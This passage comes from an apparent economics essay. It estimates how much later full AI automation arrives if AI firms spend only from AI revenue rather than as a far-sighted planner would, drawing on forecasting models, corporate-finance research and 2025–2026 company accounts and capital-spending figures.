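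Money matters more if new algorithms work only at large scale, as research by Gundlach and colleagues, which the paper cites, suggests. They find that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

capabilities = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capabilities are 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use better algorithms, while doubling T raises capabilities to 400. The formula E = KA would then overstate how well better algorithms can make up for a small budget. A company limited to its own revenue would fall further behind. However, researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large scales because they expected to have the chips, and with smaller budgets they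 might have found different ones.

### Revenue as a measure of progress

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update uses revenue as evidence of what AI can already do and takes spending from a separate projection. Under the reinvestment rule, by contrast, revenue determines spending, which determines what AI can do.

The group forecasts when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This milestone is much narrower than full automation. The group originally estimated the date from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, so the group has added two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue.

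For the revenue method, the group fits a curve to the ECI and the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer, leaving out chip makers such as Nvidia. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, so the curve is

R = R₀ × 10^((ECI − ECI₀)/15)

where R₀ is current revenue and ECI₀ is the current score, which the group puts at 161. The forecasters then guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. The curve gives the matching score, and their projection of AI progress gives the date.

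If a forecaster guesses ten times current revenue, the required score is 176, which is about a year away at the current pace of 15 points a year. The group expects revenue to grow fivefold to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's has grown about tenfold a year for several years. At the group's rate, a tenfold rise would take 14 to 17 months.

If revenue suddenly halved and stayed on the lower path, the two approaches would give different delays. In the revenue method, the leading company would need another 4.5 points to reach the same revenue, which takes three or four months at the current pace, and its access to chips wouldn't change. Under the reinvestment rule, the company would have half as much to spend, and the delay in reaching each threshold of effective compute would eventually be six months if efficiency grows by 1.4 a year, or a year if it grows by 0.7.

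If a price war halved revenue while the models stayed the same, a forecaster using the revenue method would wrongly conclude that AI was further from automating coding. Under the reinvestment rule, a price war would actually delay progress, because the company would have less money for chips. The group acknowledges that its curve leaves out profit margins and the computing power companies use to serve customers, and it adjusts for them by judgement.

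The curve also gives a rough check on the revenue elasticity. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, a unit rise in the logarithm of compute corresponds to 6.5 points, so a tenfold rise corresponds to about 15. Revenue has also risen tenfold for every 15 points, so its elasticity to effective compute is about 1. That is at the top of the range from company accounts and, like the figure from Anthropic's accounts, may be too high for the industry.

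The group's three methods give similar dates for an Automated Coder. Its simplest calculation uses the coding speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. He estimates that an Automated Coder would make them about 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 21 months and gives a date around spring 2028.

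Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because the three methods agree. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the group says they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly chose the inputs before looking at the results. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. The forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Money affects the forecasts only through the projected supply of computing, which the group last updated in December 2025. Halstead now expects more capital spending than that projection assumes.

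The table compares the sources of money in these models with the reinvestment rule.

| Model | Where the money comes from | What makes spending grow | Limit on spending | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvestment rule | AI revenue | Higher AI revenue | A fixed share of AI revenue | Depends on ε and efficiency growth |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Investors, whatever AI earns | A set rate, then a faster one once AI could automate about 6% of cognitive work | A share of world output | All cognitive work by about 2040 |
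| Davidson and colleagues | Output of the whole economy | Higher output | The share of output that goes to research | Singularity within six years if software research is fully automated |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GDP or one company's revenue | Higher GDP or revenue | The same share of either | No self-sustaining acceleration yet, in an estimate without the money loop |
| AI Futures Project | A separate projection of computing | The projected trend | None from revenue | 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, in Halstead's forecast |

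## How much later does full automation arrive than with foresight?

To estimate how much the reinvestment rule delays full automation, we need another spending path for comparison. The foresight rule gives the sharpest contrast, and Epoch AI's *GATE* provides figures for it.

### What a planner with foresight would spend

The planner in *GATE* maximises the present value of the world's consumption and, by default, knows how much effective compute each task needs. If automating sooner is worth the sacrifice, the planner can build fewer ordinary factories this year and buy chips that will earn almost nothing for years.

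A rough calculation explains why such a planner spends so much. Suppose full automation is six years away, effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 1.05 a year, and the world pays $50 trillion a year for the work AI will then be able to do. Spending 1% more each year until then buys about 1% more effective compute, which brings full automation forward by 0.01/1.05 of a year, or three and a half days. The world pays about $480 billion for that work over three and a half days. If the planner already spends I a year, the extra 1% costs 0.06 × I over the six years. The cost equals the gain when I is about $8 trillion a year, or 8% of world output. This leaves out interest and the cost of running the AI systems, both of which would lower the figure.

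The full model gives larger numbers. Epoch AI released it in March 2025 and reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. With the default settings, the planner in *GATE* immediately spends 20% of output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months after the release, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the optimum for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of output. Much of this money comes out of ordinary investment and produces little in the early years.

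Two optional settings make the planner more cautious. The first reduces the benefit the planner counts from research, to represent companies whose rivals copy their ideas. When Potlogea and Ho cut that benefit to a tenth, spending in 2025 hardly changed. When they also added the second setting, a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, spending fell to about 15% of output.

Even 15% is far more than anyone spends, and Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, may not know what it will cost to automate physical work, or may be slow to believe in a large change. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. One reason to doubt it is its default forecast of 23% world economic growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They still think the results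 are some evidence that the world spends too little on AI, leaving aside the harm AI might do.

A low capture share could explain more of the difference than the research setting does. That setting reduces only the returns to research, but AI sellers also keep only part of the value their chips produce. In the rough calculation above, firms that together expected to keep a tenth of the wage value would spend up to about $800 billion a year, or about $530 billion if full automation were nine years away. Actual spending in 2026 is in that range. The match is partly luck, since the inputs are round guesses, but low spending doesn't prove that investors are short-sighted. They may foresee full automation and expect customers to get most of the benefit.

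*GATE* can't settle the question, because it has no prices or interest rates to compare with those in real markets. The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, noted that the planner's choices would match a competitive market's if markets were complete enough, except for the spillovers from research. He recommended adding taxes, subsidies and other distortions, because they "can potentially have large effects on timelines". He also thought the distortions could raise spending, since firms competing for a near-monopoly may invest too much in the short run to strengthen their claim on it. The reinvestment rule is an extreme distortion that lowers spending, because it prevents AI firms from raising any money against future profits.

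Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was too cautious about technology. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that it seems to leave out AI that is much better or faster than people, and so how such AI could speed up research or factory building. The model's most aggressive preset was much slower than his median expectation. He praised how it handles the loop in which AI revenue pays for more chip factories, which he thought earlier models had handled less well. He said he spent only about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, and he was unsure whether some settings could address his objections.

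### A planner who expects less from AI

A planner with foresight doesn't always spend a fifth of world output on AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI industry to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, and lets a planner choose how much to invest in AI. In its cautious scenario, AI matters about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century, instead of slowing to 1.8% by 2100. In its other scenario, AI resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100.

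The share of output that this planner spends on AI first falls and then rises, because AI raises output in two ways. It speeds up research, which helps most early on, before new ideas become harder to find. If that were its only effect, the best share would fall throughout. AI also automates work, and those gains build up slowly over decades, so with automation alone the share would mostly rise.

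In the cautious future, with weak climate policy, the planner spends about 2% of output on AI in 2050 and 3.3% in 2100. In the industrial-revolution future, the share in 2100 is 5.1%, or 12.7% if governments hold warming below 2°C. Less warming does less damage to the economy, which raises the return on AI, so the planner invests more.

The figures for 2025 are closer to Epoch AI's. Ye and colleagues report the planner's spending on cutting emissions, both in total and per dollar of AI spending. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly $4 trillion of AI spending in 2025 in the cautious future and $20 trillion in the other, in 2019 dollars. The published ratios have only one significant digit, so the larger figure could be from $14 trillion to $30 trillion. Even a planner who expected AI to matter no more than computers did would have spent several times what firms actually spent.

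The model represents automation as a rising share of income going to owners of capital, so it gives no date for full automation. It is more useful for the shape of the path. A planner with foresight spends heavily at the start, while spending under the reinvestment rule starts small and grows. The two paths are therefore furthest apart in the early years, but the delay depends on the gap that remains when the foresight path reaches full automation.

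### From a gap in compute to a delay

Full automation requires the same effective compute, E*, on both paths. Suppose the foresight path reaches E* in some year, and that effective compute on the reinvestment path is then smaller by a factor G. The reinvestment path has E*/G and grows at gE, so after D more years it has

(E*/G) × e^(gE × D)

Setting this equal to E* and solving for D gives the delay:

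D = ln(G) / gE

The delay depends on how far behind the reinvestment path is when the foresight path reaches full automation, and on how fast the reinvestment path is growing. A forecaster who knows both doesn't need to know E*, the compute required for full automation, because it cancels out. E* still matters indirectly, because it determines how long the two paths have had to move apart or together.

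The table illustrates the formula with three gaps and three growth rates, and its entries are not forecasts. Each rate combines the worked year's growth in AI capital, 0.35 a year, with efficiency growth of 0.35, 0.7 or 1.4, the last of which is the recent pace.

| Gap in effective compute when foresight arrives | gE = 0.7 | gE = 1.05 | gE = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 5.6 years | 3.7 years | 2.2 years |
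| 15-fold | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 5-fold | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the gap, a large error in the gap causes only a limited error in the delay. Someone who thought the gap was 50-fold when it was 5-fold would overestimate the delay by 2.2 years in the middle column. The delay is more sensitive to the growth rate, since halving that rate doubles every delay.

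### How large is the gap?

The 50-fold gap comes from *GATE*'s March 2025 results, and firms have since closed much of it. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Potlogea and Ho's figures imply world output of about $104 trillion, so the midpoint of $730 billion is about 0.7% of it. A planner who spent 10% of output would spend 14 times as much as these four companies. The multiple would be 21 at 15% of output and 34 at 24%.

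The comparison is approximate, with errors in both directions. The companies' total includes equipment unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out every other company and all spending on research staff. World output has also grown since 2025, which widens the gaps slightly.

More importantly, a 14-fold gap in spending produces a smaller gap in effective compute, because both paths begin with the same chips and higher spending takes years to build a larger stock. A planner who already spends a tenth of world output also can't keep multiplying the budget, while firms that reinvest growing revenue can, at least until AI sellers run out of new customers.

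A simple simulation shows roughly how long the delay could be. Suppose firms spend $730 billion on AI this year. If that is 60 cents for each dollar of AI capital, as in the worked year, they have about $1.2 trillion of capital. Under foresight, spending jumps to $10.4 trillion and then rises by 3% a year. Under reinvestment, capital grows at a rate of 0.35 a year, either without limit or along a logistic curve that caps AI revenue at $5 trillion a year. Capital wears out at a rate of 0.25 a year on all three paths.

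| Year | AI capital with foresight | Reinvestment, no limit on revenue | Gap | Reinvestment, revenue limited to $5 trillion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 1 | $1.2 trillion | 1 |
| 2 | $17.6 trillion | $2.5 trillion | 7.2 | $2.2 trillion | 8.0 |
| 5 | $32.9 trillion | $7.0 trillion | 4.7 | $4.7 trillion | 7.0 |
| 10 | $47.2 trillion | $40.3 trillion | 1.2 | $9.3 trillion | 5.1 |

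The gap peaks at seven or eight after two or three years, well short of 14, and then narrows. Without a limit on revenue, it almost disappears in ten years, but by then AI firms would be earning $40 trillion a year. That is hard to believe, so the version with a limit is more reasonable.

If efficiency grows equally fast on both paths, the gap in effective compute equals the gap in capital. The next table uses the version with limited revenue and shows the resulting dates for full automation if it needs 10,000 times today's effective compute.

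| Growth of efficiency | Years to full automation with foresight | Years with reinvestment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 a year | 15.3 | 19.9 | 4.6 years |
| 0.7 a year | 8.1 | 10.2 | 2.2 years |
| 1.4 a year | 4.3 | 5.5 | 1.2 years |

At the recent pace of progress in chips and algorithms, a planner who spent over $10 trillion a year would reach full automation a little more than a year sooner than under the reinvestment rule. The gain is far larger if progress slows down, because automation then depends more on spending.

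The simulation understates the delay under reinvestment in one respect. It assumes that $1.2 trillion of AI capital earns $1.2 trillion a year, and AI companies earn far less than that. Suppose AI revenue were $200 billion. Under a strict reinvestment rule with a share of 0.6, firms could spend $120 billion, about a sixth of what the four companies plan. If their spending stayed a sixth as large, full automation would eventually arrive another 1.7 years later with gE at 1.05. A lower reinvestment share delays full automation in the same way, as halving it showed earlier.

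### Estimates of what slower compute growth would cost

Other researchers have estimated how much later AI would reach particular milestones if companies couldn't keep expanding their computing power so quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

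In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers run experiments, which also need computing power, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at a fixed fraction of the rate at which experimental compute grows. They use an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI, so when compute grows by 1%, better algorithms add almost another 1% to effective compute.

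Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates over the period, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two rates are proportional:

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

If compute growth halves, the time horizon also grows half as fast. This claim is stronger than the formula E = KA alone, under which efficiency can keep improving while budgets stay flat.

They tested one part of the model with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same algorithms for models of different sizes, so differences in performance reflect compute. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose in a nearly straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. One common slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between models and tests. The line flattened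 somewhat at the top. They attribute part of this to Llama's larger models being trained on the same amount of data as the small ones, and correcting for it raised the share of variation explained to 95%. They don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families. They also had to infer time horizons for most of the models from other benchmarks.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens during the years of fast growth.

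The delays could be even longer if the flattening at the top of the line is real, because each further improvement would then take more compute than the last. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

The weak point is the assumption that only computing power limits research on algorithms. It rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing the work of researchers without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, predicts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow progress somewhat and companies partly make up for it by investing more in algorithms. It also predicts that AI will automate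 a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for month-long tasks.

METR has since reported doubling times much shorter than seven months, so the forecast's dates are probably too late, with or without a slowdown. The proportional relationship between growth in compute and growth in the time horizon is more useful here, because it can be applied to the reinvestment rule. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, a continuous rate of about 1.5. Under the reinvestment rule, AI capital grows at 0.35 in the worked year, and with chips improving at 0.30 a year, computing power grows at 0.65. If the relationship holds, the time horizon would grow 43% as fast as before, and a doubling that used to take seven months would take sixteen. Each further doubling needed to reach the milestone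 would delay it by another nine months.

This differs from the gap formula, in which the delay stays the same however distant full automation is. The difference matters because, as the original METR study notes, long forecasts depend much more on the doubling rate than on a constant factor. Starting from a time horizon of 39 minutes and doubling every 218 days, AI reaches month-long tasks after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Halving the starting point would add one doubling, about seven months, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years. A reinvestment rule that only lowers the level of spending causes a delay like the one from a lower starting point, and a rule that also slows the growth of algorithms causes a delay like the one from a longer doubling time.

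### What lengthens or shortens the delay

Research spending therefore has the largest effect on the delay. Suppose that when full automation arrives on the foresight path, AI capital there is seven times as large as on the reinvestment path. If algorithms and chips improve at 1.4 a year regardless of budgets, effective compute on the reinvestment path grows at 1.75 a year, and the delay is ln(7)/1.75, or 1.1 years. Suppose instead that algorithms improve only as fast as firms' computing power allows, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. Firms on the reinvestment path then have fewer chips and, as a result, worse algorithms. They catch up only when their computing power has grown sevenfold, which takes ln(7)/0.65, or 3.0 years.

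The truth is probably in between. Companies learn from each other's published methods, and some improvements cost little to find. In *GATE*, research spending also improves chips, which would widen the gap further, but under the default settings the returns to research fall as chips and algorithms approach their technical limits.

Greenblatt's objection would change the calculation differently. If AI systems at some level of effective compute start improving themselves so fast that the budget no longer matters, the remaining time to full automation is the same on both paths, so firms on the reinvestment path are late only in reaching that level. For example, if firms on the foresight path reached that level two years into the simulation, the gap would be about eightfold, and the delay at a growth rate of 1.75 would be 1.2 years. The delay would then stay the same however much compute full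 automation needed.

Lead times slow AI investment more under reinvestment than under a planner. Both have to wait for chip factories and data centres, but the planner can order them years before there is revenue to pay for them. With a two-year lag, AI capital under reinvestment grows at 0.17 instead of 0.35 in the worked year. If efficiency grows at 0.7, effective compute then grows at 0.87, and a 15-fold gap takes 3.1 years to close instead of 2.6. The delay would be longer if lead times lengthen as companies expand, as Epoch AI projects. When full automation is only a few years away, though, the planner's extra chips may also arrive too late to help much.

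Missing a starting threshold could matter more than any of these, because the wait for better technology to restart the loop would add to the delay. But there is no such threshold at the revenue elasticities that company accounts suggest.

On the other hand, a planner who tries to spend 14 times as much won't get 14 times as many chips. In *GATE*, once the world is adding computing power quickly, the cost rises faster than the square of the pace. If it rose exactly with the square, 14 times the spending would buy about 3.7 times the equipment. Because 3.7 is roughly the square root of 14, the logarithm of the gap would halve, and so would the delay if the reinvestment path grew as fast as before.

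Firms that reinvest revenue pay the same higher prices as firms with foresight. With *GATE*'s default costs, AI capital in the worked year grows at only about 0.03 a year. If efficiency grows at 0.7 a year, the combined growth rate is 0.73, and closing a 3.7-fold gap takes ln(3.7)/0.73, or 1.8 years. Without these costs, the gap is 14-fold and the delay is 2.5 years. The default costs look too high for the recent past, so their true effect is likely to be smaller.

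Technical limits could also waste some of the planner's money. The *GATE* paper cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ operations. Beyond that point, more chips would still let firms run more experiments and serve more customers, but might not produce a much more capable model. A shortage of training data could have the same effect. *GATE* includes neither limit, and both would make the foresight date later, bringing it closer to the reinvestment date.

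Outside money shortens the delay because it lets firms spend more on AI than the reinvestment rule allows. If investors enable firms to keep twice as much AI capital as revenue alone would, full automation arrives about eight months sooner when effective compute grows at 1.05 a year. Firms may soon move partway towards this. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion on equipment and buildings in 2027. That would reduce the spending gap with a planner who spends 10% of output from 14-fold to about nine-fold, and holding the gap there would eventually save about five months. In the same estimate, the companies' combined cash flow is about negative $163 billion, so they would have to cover part of the bill from savings, lenders or shareholders.

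## Are AI firms really limited to what AI earns?

The reinvestment rule leaves out money from lenders and shareholders, although Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to need more than their own cash flow by 2027. Economists have studied for decades why companies might avoid outside money or fail to get it. Their work explains why firms would spend their own revenue first, but it doesn't show that they would spend only that.

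### Why outside money can be expensive

*Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (Myers and Majluf, 1984) explains why a company may turn down a profitable project if it has to sell shares to fund it. Suppose investors think an AI company's existing business is equally likely to be worth $300 billion or $100 billion. The company wants to sell shares to pay for a $100 billion data centre that will be worth $110 billion. Investors value the company at $210 billion, including the $10 billion gain, so they ask for 100/310 of the shares, or 32%, in return for their $100 billion. If the managers know that the business is really worth $300 billion, they can see that the sale would leave the old shareholders with 68% of $410 billion, or about $278 billion. The old shareholders would do better if the company cancelled the project and they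 kept the whole $300 billion business. If the company had $100 billion of savings, it would build the data centre, because it wouldn't need to sell shares.

Lenders have less reason to worry about what managers know, because they are owed the same sum whichever value is right. The theory therefore predicts that companies use their savings first, then borrow, and sell shares last. Under this theory, companies can raise outside money at a cost, while the reinvestment rule in effect assumes they can't raise any.

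A recent deal gives some idea of what borrowing actually costs. Epoch AI describes a $34.5 billion loan package that pays for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of it, and the largest part of that debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such promise, is last in line for repayment and pays 8.5%. The extra 2.75 percentage points a year is small compared with the 25% a year at which the chips wear out.

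Selling shares cost Anthropic more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company received about $79.4 billion in November 2026 for some 956 million new shares at $83 each, and that the shares opened at $111.50 the next day. At that price the new shares would have raised about $107 billion, so new investors got a discount of roughly a quarter. The information gap may explain only part of this discount, because banks often price new listings low for other reasons too.

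If raising outside money is expensive, companies should invest more when they have more cash of their own. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, tested this on 422 American manufacturers between 1970 and 1984. They grouped the companies by the share of profit they paid as dividends, reasoning that a company short of money would pay little. An extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 46 cents more investment in the lowest-paying group and 23 cents in the highest, after accounting for each company's prospects as reflected in its stock market value. The reinvestment rule is an extreme version of this result, in which investment depends only on past earnings.

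Kaplan and Zingales dispute that the pattern reveals a shortage of money in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997). They read the annual reports of the 49 companies in the low-dividend group and judged that in about 85% of cases a company could have invested more that year, because it had spare cash or unused credit. Investment followed cash flow most closely at the companies with the easiest access to money. An AI company may likewise be choosing to keep its spending in line with its revenue, and it could decide to spend more when full automation looks close.

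Moll (2014), in *Productivity Losses from Financial Frictions*, asks how long a real shortage of money would last. In his model, entrepreneurs can borrow only up to a multiple of their own wealth. Productive ones earn high profits and save them until they own enough to run their businesses at full size. This works well if the same people stay productive for a long time, but if the best entrepreneurs keep changing, the new ones always start out short of money.

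For AI, this suggests that the reinvestment rule might apply only in a company's early years. But leadership in the industry may change faster than profits build up. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes how Anthropic came from far behind to overtake OpenAI in revenue.

### Do AI companies spend less than they earn?

The reinvestment rule implies three things that the foresight rule doesn't. AI spending stays below AI revenue, because firms can't reinvest more than they earn. When revenue turns out higher or lower than expected, spending changes afterward by no more than the difference. And a new AI capability doesn't raise spending until customers pay for it. Under the foresight rule, spending can exceed revenue for years and can jump in response to any news about the future.

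Checking whether spending stays below revenue requires company accounts, which vary in quality. Anthropic's come from the prospectus for its share sale, but Rijo notes that the 2026 figures are unaudited. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, but according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, its audited statement for 2025 became public through the reporter Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, gives the same totals from the Financial Times.

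OpenAI's 2026 results come from press reports of an investor presentation, collected in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI's forecasts are even weaker evidence, because CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays them from The Information, which cited unnamed people familiar with the finances. In the table, spending is revenue plus the operating loss for the results, and revenue plus the cash burn for the forecasts.

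| Company and period | Revenue | Total spending | Spending per dollar of revenue | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 2.6 | Audited accounts, leaked |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $16.8 billion | 2.5 | Press reports |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $20.9 billion | 2.1 | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2026 forecast | $35 billion | $80 billion | 2.3 | Unnamed sources |
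| OpenAI, 2027 forecast | $105 billion | $145 billion | 1.4 | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 1.4 | Prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | 0.9 | Prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 1.0 | Prospectus, unaudited |

OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If Epoch AI is right to rely on that testimony, compute alone exceeds OpenAI's sales. Anthropic spent about as much as it earned. It made a loss in the third quarter, but would have made a profit without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

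Anthropic's reported net loss is far larger, at about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) explains that most of that loss reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, so it is a poor measure of spending.

The firms' revenue figures aren't quite comparable either. You and Bye point out that when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Some of Anthropic's sales may also not come from final customers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports the company's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival labs that train models on Claude's answers.

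The reinvestment rule describes compute spending more closely than total spending, which includes salaries and marketing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The next table combines Epoch AI's estimates with the prospectus figures that Mint and Financial Express report.

| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
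|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | 10.6 |
| January to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 1.7 |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | 0.57 |

A share of 0.57 is close to the 0.6 in the worked year. But three years earlier, Anthropic's customers paid for less than a tenth of its compute. A forecaster who applied the reinvestment rule in 2023 would have predicted that the company could never grow large enough for the rule to fit.

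### Who pays for the chips?

Even in 2026, an AI lab's accounts make it look more self-financing than the industry is, because labs mostly rent their chips. The $34.5 billion loan package pays for the equipment up front, while Anthropic pays for it gradually over five years. In the year of purchase, the industry therefore invests several times what appears in Anthropic's costs, and most of the difference is in the accounts of the companies that own the data centres.

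Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collect the capital spending of the five largest.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $83 billion | $132 billion | $200 billion | $285 billion |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $53 billion | $91 billion | $180 billion | $255 billion |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $44 billion | $65 billion | $175 billion | $250 billion |
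| Meta | $31 billion | $39 billion | $72 billion | $135 billion | $195 billion |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $7 billion | $21 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| Total | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |

Later guidance for 2026 was slightly higher for the first four, at $720 billion to $740 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 column themselves from contracts, leases and statements in company filings.

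If the 2022 level of this spending represents ordinary spending on warehouses, offices and older cloud services, about $600 billion of the 2026 total is for AI. You and Bye cite an estimate from the research firm Exponential View that generative AI was earning about $175 billion a year worldwide in June 2026. If all of that had gone on equipment, with nothing left for electricity or staff, it would have covered 29% of the $600 billion, so outside money paid for about 70% or more. That share could be lower if AI has greatly raised advertising income at Google and Meta, because the added income counts as AI revenue.

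Profits from other businesses have been the main source of that outside money. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Until then, their advertising, retail, software and cloud businesses together brought in enough cash to cover it, although some of the companies borrowed anyway. If Bank of America's 2027 estimate of negative $163 billion is the cash left after capital spending of up to $1.16 trillion, operations would still cover about 86% of that spending, and the rest would come from savings, lenders and shareholders.

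Oracle relies much more heavily on lenders and investors. Wachter and Wachter report that in February 2026 it set up a $50 billion financing programme for the following year's construction, nearly half of what they expect it to spend.

Some obligations don't yet count as capital spending. Microsoft's signed leases on data centres that haven't opened grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. The debt behind Anthropic's build-out is in separate companies that developers and lenders created to own the chips and buildings.

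### Do revenue surprises change spending?

Anthropic's growth early in 2026 was an unusually large surprise. In May, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company could grow 80-fold that year, according to a New York Times report cited in Parekh's *AI*. Clubic's *It surprised us* (2026) adds that Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold growth. Revenue that triples every quarter grows about 80-fold in a year, and Anthropic's had just tripled in one quarter.

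Anthropic's revenue didn't keep growing at that pace. Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it was a year earlier, so a plan for tenfold growth would have been roughly a fifth too small. To fill the gap, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter, about half of that quarter's compute spending.

The increase in Anthropic's spending fits the reinvestment rule well. Between the first and third quarters, its quarterly revenue rose by $12.2 billion and its operating expenses by $11.1 billion. Without the donation charges, expenses rose by $9.1 billion, or about 75 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

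However, planning for tenfold growth means betting on future revenue. A company that spent only what it had already earned couldn't have reserved that much capacity in advance.

A lack of money doesn't explain Anthropic's caution either. According to Nolan, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough for more than eight quarters of operating expenses. Kaplan and Zingales described this situation, in which a company's spending follows its revenue although it could afford to spend more. Amodei has said he fears bankruptcy if he orders too much compute. At a conference in December 2025, he complained about rivals "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, thinks Sam Altman's more aggressive buying at OpenAI now looks like the better decision, because demand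 for compute grew faster than Anthropic expected.

Anthropic's contracts have grown far faster than its spending. Its prospectus lists about $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, around half of it due by the end of 2030, according to Mint. The part due by then averages roughly $106 billion a year, while annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. The commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two versions of the prospectus a week apart, Rijo reports. If Anthropic kept spending 57% of its revenue on compute, it would need about $186 billion of revenue a year on average to meet the payments due by the end of 2030.

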